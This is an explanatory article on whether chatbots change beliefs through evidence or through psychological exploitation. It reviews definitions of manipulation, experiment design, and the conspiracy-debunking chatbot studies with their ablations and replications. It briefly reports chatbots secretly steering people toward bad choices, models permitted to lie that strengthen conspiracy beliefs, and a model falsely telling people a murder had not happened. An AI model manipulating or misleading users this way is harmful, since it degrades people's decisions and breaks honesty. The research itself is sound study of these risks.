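# Whether language models persuade through evidence or through psychological exploitation

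## What would count as persuasion by evidence, and what as exploitation?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, usually a chatbot, to change what people believe or do. Modern chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to converse on almost any subject. A few minutes of conversation with one can shift a person's political opinions or weaken their belief in a conspiracy theory. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and found that AI changed political opinions more than elite competitive debaters did. Researchers disagree about whether these systems persuade with facts and arguments or by exploiting people's biases, fears and personal weaknesses. To settle this, they first need to decide what would count as each, and how an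 experiment could distinguish them.

Suppose a chatbot talks with Maya about lowering the speed limit on her city's residential streets from 30 to 20 miles per hour, and her support rises from 40 to 60 out of 100. The chatbot might have pointed out that a car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 20 has about 44% of the energy it has at 30. It might instead have asked her to picture her own son lying in the road, and whether she could live with having opposed the change. Or it might have falsely claimed that a neighbouring city cut child deaths by 80% in the year after it lowered its limit. Her ratings alone would not show which of these messages she had received.

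### How philosophers define manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the proposals into three broad groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising is popularly imagined to do, would exclude almost everything, since guilt trips and scare stories leave people able to deliberate. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulative influence as influence that its target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. But nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, and most people would call them manipulative. Counting every non-rational influence would be too broad,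 because it would condemn graphic warnings about smoking, which seem a fair way to bring home a danger that people already know about. Maya's imagined son is a similarly unclear case. Fear is a fitting response to a dangerous street, so whether the appeal is fair depends largely on how dangerous her street is.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or a focus on the wrong thing. Iago does all of this to Othello. The philosopher Claudia Mills says a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. This covers both Maya's false statistic and an exaggerated fear. *Interpersonal Manipulation* ranks the trickery account as the most influential, but argues that it fails in the cases that matter most. One difficulty is that emotional blackmail and nagging, which are the central cases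 for pressure accounts, seem to work without any trick. A patient who takes a pill to avoid annoying the doctor has neither weighed the medical reasons nor fallen for a lie. However, most philosophers who write about pressure claim that it is only one form of manipulation.

Robert Noggle has tried to unify the different accounts of manipulation by defining it as influence that works by inducing a mistake, while Shlomo Cohen denies that any strict definition is possible. Anne Barnhill's suggestion is probably the most useful for experiments. She argues that in applied work people can often skip the definition, identify the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint, and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. This suits experiments because researchers can add or remove a specific feature, which they can't do with manipulation as such.

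Mills also argues that a manipulator cares only whether a reason moves the target, so a bad reason will serve as well as a sound one, and sometimes better. From here on, psychological exploitation means influence that works through a bias, emotion or vulnerability and would work equally well if the reasons offered were bad. This definition leaves out intentions, which helps because philosophers dispute whether a language model has any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to handle that problem, from dropping the requirement that manipulation be intentional to saying that software exerts only "manipulation-like" influence. Researchers can investigate whether a bad reason would have moved Maya just as far by studying her and the conversation, without deciding what goes on inside the model.

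### How AI researchers draw the line

The definitions that AI developers use draw a good deal on this philosophy. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, has the most detailed set. Under its definitions, an AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

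They also separate harm done by the process from harm done by the outcome. Manipulation harms the way a person decides, even when the decision turns out well. Rational persuasion doesn't, but it can still end badly, as when someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal and the child is allergic to an ingredient. The team ranked deception and strategies such as fearmongering among the techniques with the highest risk of process harm. The lowest was personalization, which means giving the model data about a person so that it can adapt its case. If a chatbot makes a sound argument about the speed of trains to a traveller in a hurry, tailoring it to the traveller doesn't make it less sound.

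El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice." Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. There is a further problem when people start counting. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, keep misrepresentation in the definition, and add that a person is rationally persuaded only if the evidence withstands their scrutiny. To measure how often a model manipulates, however, they look for eight cues:

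- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency

An invented accident statistic delivered in a calm tone fits none of them. *CogManip* (2026), a standard set of tests for manipulative behaviour in language models, defines manipulation differently again. It requires the influence to be covert, and one of its three categories covers the manipulation of information, including false claims to authority. Two studies that both report a rate of manipulation can therefore have measured rather different things.

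The invented statistic does not fit neatly under either evidence or exploitation. If Maya believes that a neighbouring city cut child deaths by 80%, it is sensible for her to support the lower limit. She has reasoned properly from a false claim, and no psychological bias has been exploited, but she has still been misled. True statements can mislead too. A chatbot could list every city where deaths fell after such a change and leave out those where they rose. Misleading someone with statements that are each true is called paltering. So there is a middle possibility, in which people respond to what looks like evidence in the same way whether or not it is any good.

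According to the elaboration likelihood model, the best-known psychological theory of persuasion, people process a message more carefully when they care about the issue and have the time and knowledge to think it through. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who set out the model in 1986, held that people who think carefully respond to the strength of the arguments and form attitudes that tend to last. People who think less carefully rely on heuristic cues, which are shortcuts for judging a case, such as its length, its fluency, the speaker's apparent expertise or the number of arguments. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that emotional framing can work in the same way, swaying a judgment regardless of the argument's merits. The two kinds of processing are ends of a continuum, and the same message can persuade through either. A paragraph full of figures, for example, may persuade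 readers because they have worked through the figures or only because they noticed how many there are.

### Three tests

Asking whether a chatbot "manipulated" someone is less useful than asking how their opinion would have shifted if the conversation had been different.

**Removal.** An ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient of a treatment to see whether the effect survives, can test whether the effect depends on the facts. If Maya moves 20 points with or without the physics, the physics made no difference. If she stays at 40 without it, the facts were necessary, although they may have worked as a cue rather than as an argument.

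The **truth** test is whether the persuasive effect depends on the facts being true. Researchers can instruct a model to use only accurate statements (a truth constraint) or to invent some, and compare the results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a different task. Its 320 participants made predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw a written explanation. The explanations made people follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so accuracy barely changed. When persuasion fails the truth test, the listener's agreement is no sign that the claim was true. The listener need not have been foolish, since someone like Maya has no way to check a statistic about another city in the middle of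 a chat.

One test is whether the person would endorse the influence after learning how it worked. Tarsney (2024) uses a similar idea in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defining a statement as deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would hold under "semi-ideal" conditions, and as manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would make under those conditions. In an experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), some participants took advice from chatbots that were secretly steering them towards bad options. Between 76% and 87% of these participants, depending on the chatbot version, found the chatbots helpful. Satisfaction before people learn how they were influenced is therefore very weak evidence that they would endorse the influence. Their answers afterwards should also be interpreted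 carefully, since some people will object to any influence from a machine, however honest.

Taken together, the tests separate the possibilities that a before-and-after rating runs together.

| Change to the conversation | If evidence persuades | If apparent evidence persuades | If exploitation persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the facts | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks | Effect survives |
| Replace true facts with false ones | Effect shrinks | Effect survives | Effect survives |
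| Explain how the influence worked | Person stands by the change | Person stands by it only if the claims hold up | Person probably objects |

Real results will be a matter of degree. An effect that falls by half when the facts are removed suggests a mixture of evidence and exploitation. The tests can also produce different results for different people in the same experiment, since an engineer may check the arithmetic that Maya takes on trust.

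### How an experiment measures persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard design. Adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to a conversation of two to ten turns with a model that argued for a set position, or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the same statements again.

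The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement, in points on the 0–100 scale, between people who had the persuasive conversation and the control group. Suppose 200 people talk to the persuasive chatbot, 200 are in the control group, and both groups start at an average of 50. Afterwards the chatbot group averages 62 and the control group 52. The chatbot group rose by 12 points, but the control group rose by 2 without the persuasive conversation, perhaps because answering a question makes people think about it. The persuasive effect is therefore 62 − 52 = 10 points. The researchers can attribute those 10 points to the conversation because they assigned people to groups at random. If people had chosen their own group, those who chose the chatbot might have been easier to persuade.

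A follow-up repeats the ratings later. If the groups are at 56 and 52 after a month, the remaining effect is 4 points, or 40% of the original. Hackenburg and colleagues observed similar persistence for GPT-4o in 2025, with between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remaining after one month.

These numbers are easy to misread. An average of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest not at all. Percentages can also make a modest difference sound large. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, a difference of 2.94 points. Dropouts could also skew the results, because people whom the chatbot annoyed may be more likely to leave. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. The main results held when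 the researchers repeated the analysis as if none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

The choice of control group affects what a study's results mean. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so both groups talked to an AI but only one heard a political case. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group flip through cards that argued for one side, and reported the odds that people switched sides or hardened their view. Their results show what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading, and can't be compared directly with an effect measured in points.

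A design like this establishes that the conversation changed minds. To learn which part of it did so, researchers have to vary the parts, which they can do with prompts, post-training or a reward model. A prompt is the written instruction a model receives before the conversation, for instance to tell stories or cite evidence. Post-training is further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from its main body of text. A reward model is a separate model that scores candidate replies, here by predicted persuasiveness, so that the chatbot can send the highest-scoring of a dozen or more.

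Each of these methods changes more than one thing. Marusich and colleagues point out that it is hard to write texts that differ only in persuasiveness, and that asking a model for different persuasive styles also produces texts of very different lengths. If an experimenter tells a chatbot to stop using facts, its replies may also become shorter and vaguer, and a drop in persuasion could come from the missing facts, the shorter length or the vagueness.

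## Can a conversation with an AI lastingly weaken a conspiracy belief?

Conspiracy theories explain events as the result of secret plots by powerful people. Psychologists have often treated these beliefs as a standard example of ones that evidence can't change, which makes them a hard test for the idea that chatbots persuade with facts. In the best-known experiments, published in *Science* in September 2024, a conversation of about eight minutes with a chatbot weakened such beliefs, and the change was still there two months later. The researchers have since corrected their data, and they and others have repeated the experiment with other models and other theories.

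### Why facts might fail

According to the needs-based theory, people adopt conspiracy theories because they satisfy psychological needs, such as the need for control, certainty, security or a feeling of being unique. Giving up the belief would mean losing those benefits, so believers have a motive to ignore evidence against it. Many also don't want to break with groups that share their belief. If this is right, reciting facts should have almost no effect, and a chatbot that did change a believer's mind would probably have done so by appealing to those needs instead.

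In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand proposed that earlier corrections had failed because they were too generic. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the sceptics who argue with them, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, most of which a standard leaflet will miss.

There is good evidence that believers' reasons vary this much. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues asked believers to explain their beliefs in their own words. Among the 112 participants who discussed the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one person.

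Earlier corrections had small effects on average. One review that the 2024 paper cites combined 273 results and found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are). But some of that work showed arguments to randomly chosen survey-takers, many of whom may have had little belief to lose because they never believed the theory. Researchers also disagree about how well corrections work on other topics. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, dispute a review that found no reliable average effect for corrections of false claims about science.

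### The 2024 experiments, step by step

Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran two experiments with American adults from an online survey panel. Both followed the same steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory that they found credible, and then the evidence that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into a one-sentence statement.
3. Participants rated their confidence in that statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only people who gave it at least 50.
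4. Participants had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. For a randomly chosen group the model argued against the theory. For the control group it discussed American healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions.
5. Everyone rated the same statement again.

Before arguing against a theory, the model received the participant's reasons for believing it, their rating, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them. This allowed belief tailoring, which means answering the particular reasons a person gives for a belief and requires no profile of the person. If someone thinks NASA staged the moon landings because the flag seems to wave, a tailored reply can point out that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge, whereas a general lecture on the Apollo programme might not mention the flag at all.

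Participants knew that they were talking to an AI. Its replies were often hundreds of words long and drew on its training, since it had no web access. The first experiment opened with a questionnaire about 15 well-known conspiracy theories, which might have suggested ideas to participants. The second experiment omitted it.

### What changed, and for how long

In the corrected data, the conversation reduced belief by about 20% of its starting level, so someone who began at 80 would typically end at about 64, still leaning towards the theory. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a follow-up that reanalyses the 2024 experiments, puts the persuasive effect at 17.0 points in the first experiment and 12.8 points in the second. Its samples of 753 and 1,302 participants differ very slightly from those in the corrected data.

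The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months. According to the original article, average belief after two months was within a tenth of a point of its level right after the conversation. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of these people had returned to their starting belief, average belief still differed from the control group's by 12.7 points.

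The conversation also somewhat reduced belief in theories it had not touched. Among the questionnaire's theories that a participant had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points after the debunking conversation and by 3.3 points in the control group, again in the original figures, so the conversation accounted for about 6 points. This is hard to interpret, because participants would lower these ratings if they had learned to ask for better evidence or if they were trying to please the researchers.

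Later evidence on spillover to other conspiracy beliefs is mixed. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used language models to debunk conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk within days of each event. The conversations immediately lowered belief by about 7 points, roughly half the usual effect, at a time when few facts were known. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were less inclined to see a cover-up in a second attempt on his life. A month after the Kirk conversations, the planned comparison showed no effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan, although general conspiracy belief was about 3 points lower.

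For the 2024 paper, a professional fact-checker examined 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo had made in a set of representative conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. This makes it unlikely that the model persuaded people with false claims. But checking claims one at a time can't rule out paltering (misleading people with true statements) or show that the claims persuaded people because they were true.

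### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the journal investigates. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reported that the screening rules in the article did not match those in the published analysis code and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The authors had investigated after learning that some of their figures were hard to reproduce. They told the journal that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was evaluating those results when it published the notice.

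The corrected data have been public since 29 September 2026, in an update to *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). After screening, the first experiment has 748 participants and the second has 1,346. The primary analyses cover 2,044 people with complete ratings, down from the 2,190 in the original abstract. The revised abstract still reports that the conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and that the reduction persisted at two months and extended to other conspiracy theories.

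The errors therefore changed who was in the analysis much more than they changed the result. Still, the people who made the errors also corrected them, so new experiments are a better check than reanalyzing the same data.

### Replications

Rabb and colleagues tested antisemitic conspiracy theories. Under the needs-based theory, these should be especially resistant to facts because they are centuries old and bound up with prejudice. In January 2025, the team recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one such theory and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue against it. Belief fell by 13.1 points more than in a control group that talked about working from home. This is close to the 2024 results, which came from a different company's model.

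*Just the Facts* repeated the original design with GPT-5.2. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 in the debunking group and by 1.4 points in the control group, an effect of about 13 points. Among participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% of the debunking group finished below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. GPT-5.2 was not clearly more persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo, though the samples and screening differed too much for a fair comparison. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested 955 people and found that belief fell by similar amounts whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert.

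All of these studies share authors with the original, but the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so his statement is evidence that the effect exists but is of little help in estimating its size.

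The replications are hard for the needs-based theory to explain, but they don't refute it. If a belief meets a need, it should be harder to change in people who care about it most. In *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.8 points among people who called their theory very or extremely important to their worldview, and 14.7 points among everyone else. That gap could be due to chance, but a similar pattern in the second 2024 experiment was statistically significant. Rabb and colleagues also found a weaker effect among participants with the strongest antisemitic beliefs. So attachment to a theory probably reduces the effect of evidence without eliminating it. The most committed believers, such as those who organise around a theory, may also be missing from paid online surveys.

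### Did people really change their minds?

Ratings can fall for reasons other than a change of mind, such as regression to the mean. If researchers select people because they gave a high rating, some of those people will have been unusually confident that day, and their next rating will tend to be lower whatever happens in between. Researchers selected the control groups in the same way, so the same drop should appear there. In *Just the Facts*, control ratings fell by only 1.4 points, so regression to the mean explains little of the immediate effect.

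Another possibility is that people gave up a detail but kept the theory. The statement that participants rated sometimes included their own evidence, so someone who believed the moon landing was staged might rate it lower after learning that a rod held the flag out, while still thinking NASA faked the landing. *Just the Facts* tested this by leaving the evidence out of the statement. Belief fell by 13.3 points with the shorter statement and by 10.9 with the usual one, a difference that could be due to chance.

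The most serious objection is that people say what they think researchers want to hear, which psychologists call a demand effect. A control conversation about cats and dogs doesn't rule this out, because it gives no hint of what the researchers hope to find. Rabb and colleagues therefore added a third group, which read only a message calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this message did. The message must have lowered belief by about 4 points compared with the control conversation.

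A demand effect could explain at most about 4 of the 13 points if the message made the researchers' wishes as plain as the conversation did. That assumption is generous, because holding out through three rounds of argument may be more awkward than ignoring a line of text. But two other results count against the objection. Participants eager to please would presumably also have raised their rating of how favourably they saw Jews. The average rating barely moved, although it rose by about 7 points among the 266 participants who had started out unfavourable. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds should have made the desired answer more obvious, but it did not detectably alter the effect. A demand effect may inflate the numbers somewhat, but it's unlikely to account for most of them.

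### What durability can and cannot show

The effect has not always lasted as well as it did in the first 2024 experiment, where it persisted almost fully. Rabb and colleagues contacted their participants again after about five weeks, and 896 of the 1,224 replied. The team estimated that 49% of the immediate change remained. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 straight after it, and was 70.3 at the follow-up, so 80% of the original fall appeared to remain. The two figures differ mainly because belief in the control group also fell slightly over those weeks. Some of the debunking group's lower belief would therefore have happened anyway, so 49% is the better estimate of how much of the conversation's effect lasted.

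Costello, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2024 that how long the effect lasts is a clue to how the persuasion worked, because under the elaboration likelihood model, carefully considered attitudes should last longer than others. Persistence does count against some explanations, such as a passing mood or a wish to end the conversation politely, because both should wear off within two months.

But a change in belief can last for reasons other than careful thought. The follow-up surveys showed people the same statement again, and some may have remembered their last answer and stuck to it. Others may not have heard anyone argue for the theory in the meantime. A change can also last when it is based on a falsehood. If a chatbot gave Maya an invented figure about child deaths in a neighbouring city, she would have no reason to drop it two months later unless someone corrected it. This is a real possibility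 with conspiracy theories, since Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models allowed to lie could also strengthen belief in them.

An effect that fades is no easier to interpret. People forget the figures that convinced them and come across new arguments for the other side, so a belief that grows stronger again after a month may still have weakened for good reasons in the first place.

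## Which part of the debunking conversation does the work?

A debunking conversation contains a lot besides facts. The chatbot is patient and polite, writes at length, and answers objections, and some people regard a machine as more impartial than a person. Any of these could be why believers lower their ratings. *Just the Facts* is the most detailed attempt to separate them. In two experiments with a total of 2,193 American adults, the researchers removed possible causes one at a time and measured how much of the effect was left.

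Researchers have considered four explanations for why debunking conversations change people's beliefs. Suppose someone believes that explosives brought down the World Trade Center, because burning jet fuel can't melt steel. The content of the replies might persuade them, for example by explaining that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, so the fires didn't need to melt it. They might give way because they trust the chatbot as a neutral and well-informed source. The conversational format could matter, since a patient exchange may make people less defensive or wear down their objections. Or the change could be an artifact of measurement, if people concede the point about jet fuel but still believe in the explosives.

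### Changing one feature at a time

The first experiment used GPT-4 and included 1,290 people, who on average rated their own conspiracy theory at 82 out of 100 before the conversation. A baseline group of 333 had the same kind of conversation as in the original 2024 experiments. Seven other groups, of 127 to 164 people each, had a version with one feature changed.

This experiment compared belief before and after the conversation but had no control group, so some of the measured drop would probably have happened anyway.

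| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points (95% interval) | Difference from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | |
| Warning that the AI will try to change the person's mind | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Debate between the person and the AI | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Instruction to inform, not persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
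| Shorter replies | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Rated statement without the person's own evidence | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| First rating before the person describes their evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| No facts or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

The 95% intervals show roughly which true values are compatible with the data. The differences adjust for each person's starting belief, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the averages.

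The warning and the debate tested whether people were persuaded because the AI seemed neutral. In the baseline version, participants read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental" and read nothing about persuasion. In the other two versions, they were either warned that it would try to change their minds or told to expect a debate in which each side would try to persuade the other. Both should have put participants on guard, but neither detectably reduced the effect.

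Telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them didn't either. The model still had to explain which claims about the theory were true or false, and what that implied for the theory as a whole, so people received the counterarguments.

The instruction to be brief cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588, and the number of factual claims by about a third. Belief fell more than in any other version, although the difference from baseline could easily be due to chance. Length is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the baseline conversation worked.

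The remaining two changes were checks on measurement. In one, the rated statement left out the person's own evidence, and the effect did not shrink. In the other, participants rated the theory before writing about their evidence, in case the writing had distorted their starting ratings by making them more confident or by showing them how little they knew. Belief fell by about as much as in the baseline group.

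These groups were too small to reliably detect modest differences. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 6 to 7 points, more than half of the baseline fall. The researchers estimated at least a 97% probability that each version, except the one without facts, kept at least half of the effect. An AI's apparent neutrality could therefore still contribute two or three points undetected.

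### One message instead of a conversation

The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and did include a control group. To test the effect of the conversational format, it gave some of its 903 participants the usual debunking conversation and others a single message that answered the reasons they had given for their belief, with no chance to reply.

The single message had a persuasive effect of 10.3 points (95% interval 6.9 to 13.7), compared with 13.1 points (9.7 to 16.5) for the full conversation. It kept an estimated 79% of the effect (interval 58% to 101%), with an average of 19 factual claims compared with 43 in the conversation.

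Conversation probably adds something, but a single message produces most of the effect. It's hard to judge how much conversation adds because 5.1% of the conversation group left before the final rating, compared with only 0.8% of the single-message group. If none of the dropouts changed their minds, the gap narrows slightly, with effects of 12.5 points for the conversation and 10.3 for the single message.

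### What the model did without facts

The effect weakened sharply only when the researchers forbade the model to appeal to reason, including through counterevidence, alternative explanations or critical thinking. They still told it to be clear that it thought the theory was false. Under these instructions, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. Among people who had started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% finished below it, compared with 16.5% in the baseline group.

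The model mostly followed this instruction. Its conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Instead, it told stories about false beliefs, drew analogies and appealed to people's feelings. About 91% of its opening messages encouraged empathy, for example by asking people to think of the victims of 9/11 and the first responders.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate the opening messages for building rapport and finding common ground. The conversations without facts scored about the same as the baseline, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain why they persuaded people so little. The brief and inform-only versions scored more than a standard deviation lower on rapport but kept most of their evidence, and they persuaded people about as well as the baseline. These results strongly support the content explanation.

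The effect that remained without facts was small, and some of it may be ordinary drift. Ratings in the second experiment's control group fell by 1.4 points. Subtracting that fall leaves an effect of about 2.4 points, roughly a quarter of the baseline effect after the same subtraction. The appeals to feeling may have moved some people. Others may have deferred to an AI that had plainly told them they were wrong, or guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. In the study of antisemitic theories, a message that condemned the belief without arguing against it lowered ratings by about 4 points.

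Questions can also weaken a belief. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024) reports that people tended to become less convinced of a conspiracy theory after considering their reasons for believing it and their reservations, and that a chatbot that probed people's justifications could also reduce belief. Such questioning persuades by getting people to examine their own evidence, so the ban on critical thinking in *Just the Facts* probably ruled much of it out.

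The comparison is weaker if the ban made the model clumsy, which it may have. The model had to tell people they were wrong without saying why, which would make most people sound evasive. A believer who asked for a reason would have received an analogy or some sympathy. A chatbot with good instructions for emotional persuasion might have done considerably better, so the result doesn't set an upper limit on how well emotional appeals can work.

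The ban also removed facts, citations, precision and logical argument together, so the experiment shows that the combination matters, but not which part of it. Removing the facts cannot show whether they had to be true, either.

### What the AI wrote, and what people said about it

GPT-4o rated the opening messages on 16 strategies, which the researchers combined into five groups. They compared these ratings with the change in belief, using the baseline conversations and the three versions that altered the model's instructions for the debate. Messages that scored one standard deviation higher on factual and logical rebuttal were associated with a 4.9-point larger fall in belief (95% interval 2.3 to 7.3). For citing sources and experts, the fall was 3.2 points larger (1.4 to 5.2). Rapport, storytelling, and appeals to harm and empathy had no clear association with the change.

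These ratings are much weaker evidence than the experiment. The researchers chose the analysis after the fact, and they didn't randomly assign strategies within each version of the conversation. When a theory has a well-documented refutation, the model has more to say against it, and believers may also give it up more easily. Rebuttal would then correlate with persuasion even if it contributed little.

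The ratings also overpredict the effect of removing facts. Given the missing strategies, belief should have fallen about 16 points less than in the baseline conversations, but it fell about 8 points less. The estimated benefit of a better rebuttal is therefore probably too large, at least for conversations as unusual as these.

Within each version, opening messages that contained more specific facts scored slightly lower for rebuttal. GPT-4o gave high scores for contradicting the person's claims, offering other explanations and pointing out faulty logic, all of which a message can do with a few well-chosen facts. GPT-5.2 also relied more on inference than GPT-4 did. About 16% of its claims were about things like what evidence should exist if the theory were true, compared with 4% of GPT-4's.

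When people whose ratings fell in the first experiment explained what they had found persuasive in the AI's comments, they overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People whose ratings had not fallen complained of shallow answers, too little evidence, and bias. This fits the content explanation, but asking about the AI's comments invites answers about content. People may also prefer to think they changed their minds for good reasons, and may not notice the influence of a friendly tone.

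One result from the second experiment fits poorly with the content explanation. People who had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their beliefs about as much as everyone else. If counterevidence changes minds, they should have changed less, because they had less left to learn. The researchers suggest that the earlier arguments were generic, while the AI's were detailed and addressed each person's particular reasons. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the AI's arguments were new to participants.

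Other data fit the explanation better. In the first 2024 experiment, the persuasive effect was about 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation of open-minded thinking, the disposition to revise beliefs when the evidence goes against them. Participants answered the questions measuring this disposition about 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded may have led some to describe themselves as more open-minded. However, the debunking and control groups gave very similar answers, which makes this less likely.

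### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

The persuasive effect was larger among people who trusted AI more. In pooled data from the GPT-5.2 experiment and the two from 2024 (2,594 participants), it was 10.7 points among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average and 17.4 points among those one standard deviation above. The substantial effect among sceptics of AI counts against the idea that persuasion depends on deference. But people who trust AI may differ from others in many ways, so a better test is to vary who participants think they are talking to.

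In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, neither introducing the AI as an expert nor giving it a human-like tone made a significant difference. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that two rounds with GPT-4o lowered belief by about 12 points for conspiracy theories and 6 points for other poorly supported ideas. However, the attempt to pass the AI off as a human expert only partly succeeded. In the expert group, 45% of people later described the speaker as human, and 21% mentioned that it might have been an AI. This would have made any effect of the label harder to detect.

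In *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, an experiment with 554 people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19, the chatbot was less persuasive when it was labeled as an AI. Belief fell by 7.1 points under the AI label and by 12.9 points under a human label, a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). Belief rose by 0.8 points in the control group. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral, contrary to what the source explanation would predict.

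Part of that gap may come from the writing style. The researchers had a prompt that instructed a model to make messages sound human by cutting praise, rhetorical questions and encyclopedic detail, going straight to the counterarguments, and adding a few small errors. If they applied it only to the human-labelled messages, participants may have reacted to the blunter style as well as the label. Some of the beliefs were also not clearly false. The researchers classed a laboratory origin of the virus as a conspiracy theory in the screening prompt but as disputed in the debating prompt.

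Both experiments found that belief fell whether the chatbot was presented as a human or as an AI, although their results for the label differed. The conversation can therefore work whether or not people think they are talking to a machine.

### When there are few facts to cite

If facts are what persuade people, a chatbot should be less persuasive when few facts are known. Costello and colleagues tested this in conversations about the Trump and Kirk shootings. The shootings were too recent to be in the models' training data, so the researchers supplied a summary of confirmed facts, discredited rumours and open questions. They used Gemini Pro 1.5 for the Trump conversations and Gemini Pro 2.5, which could check facts on the web, for the Kirk conversations. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model still wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

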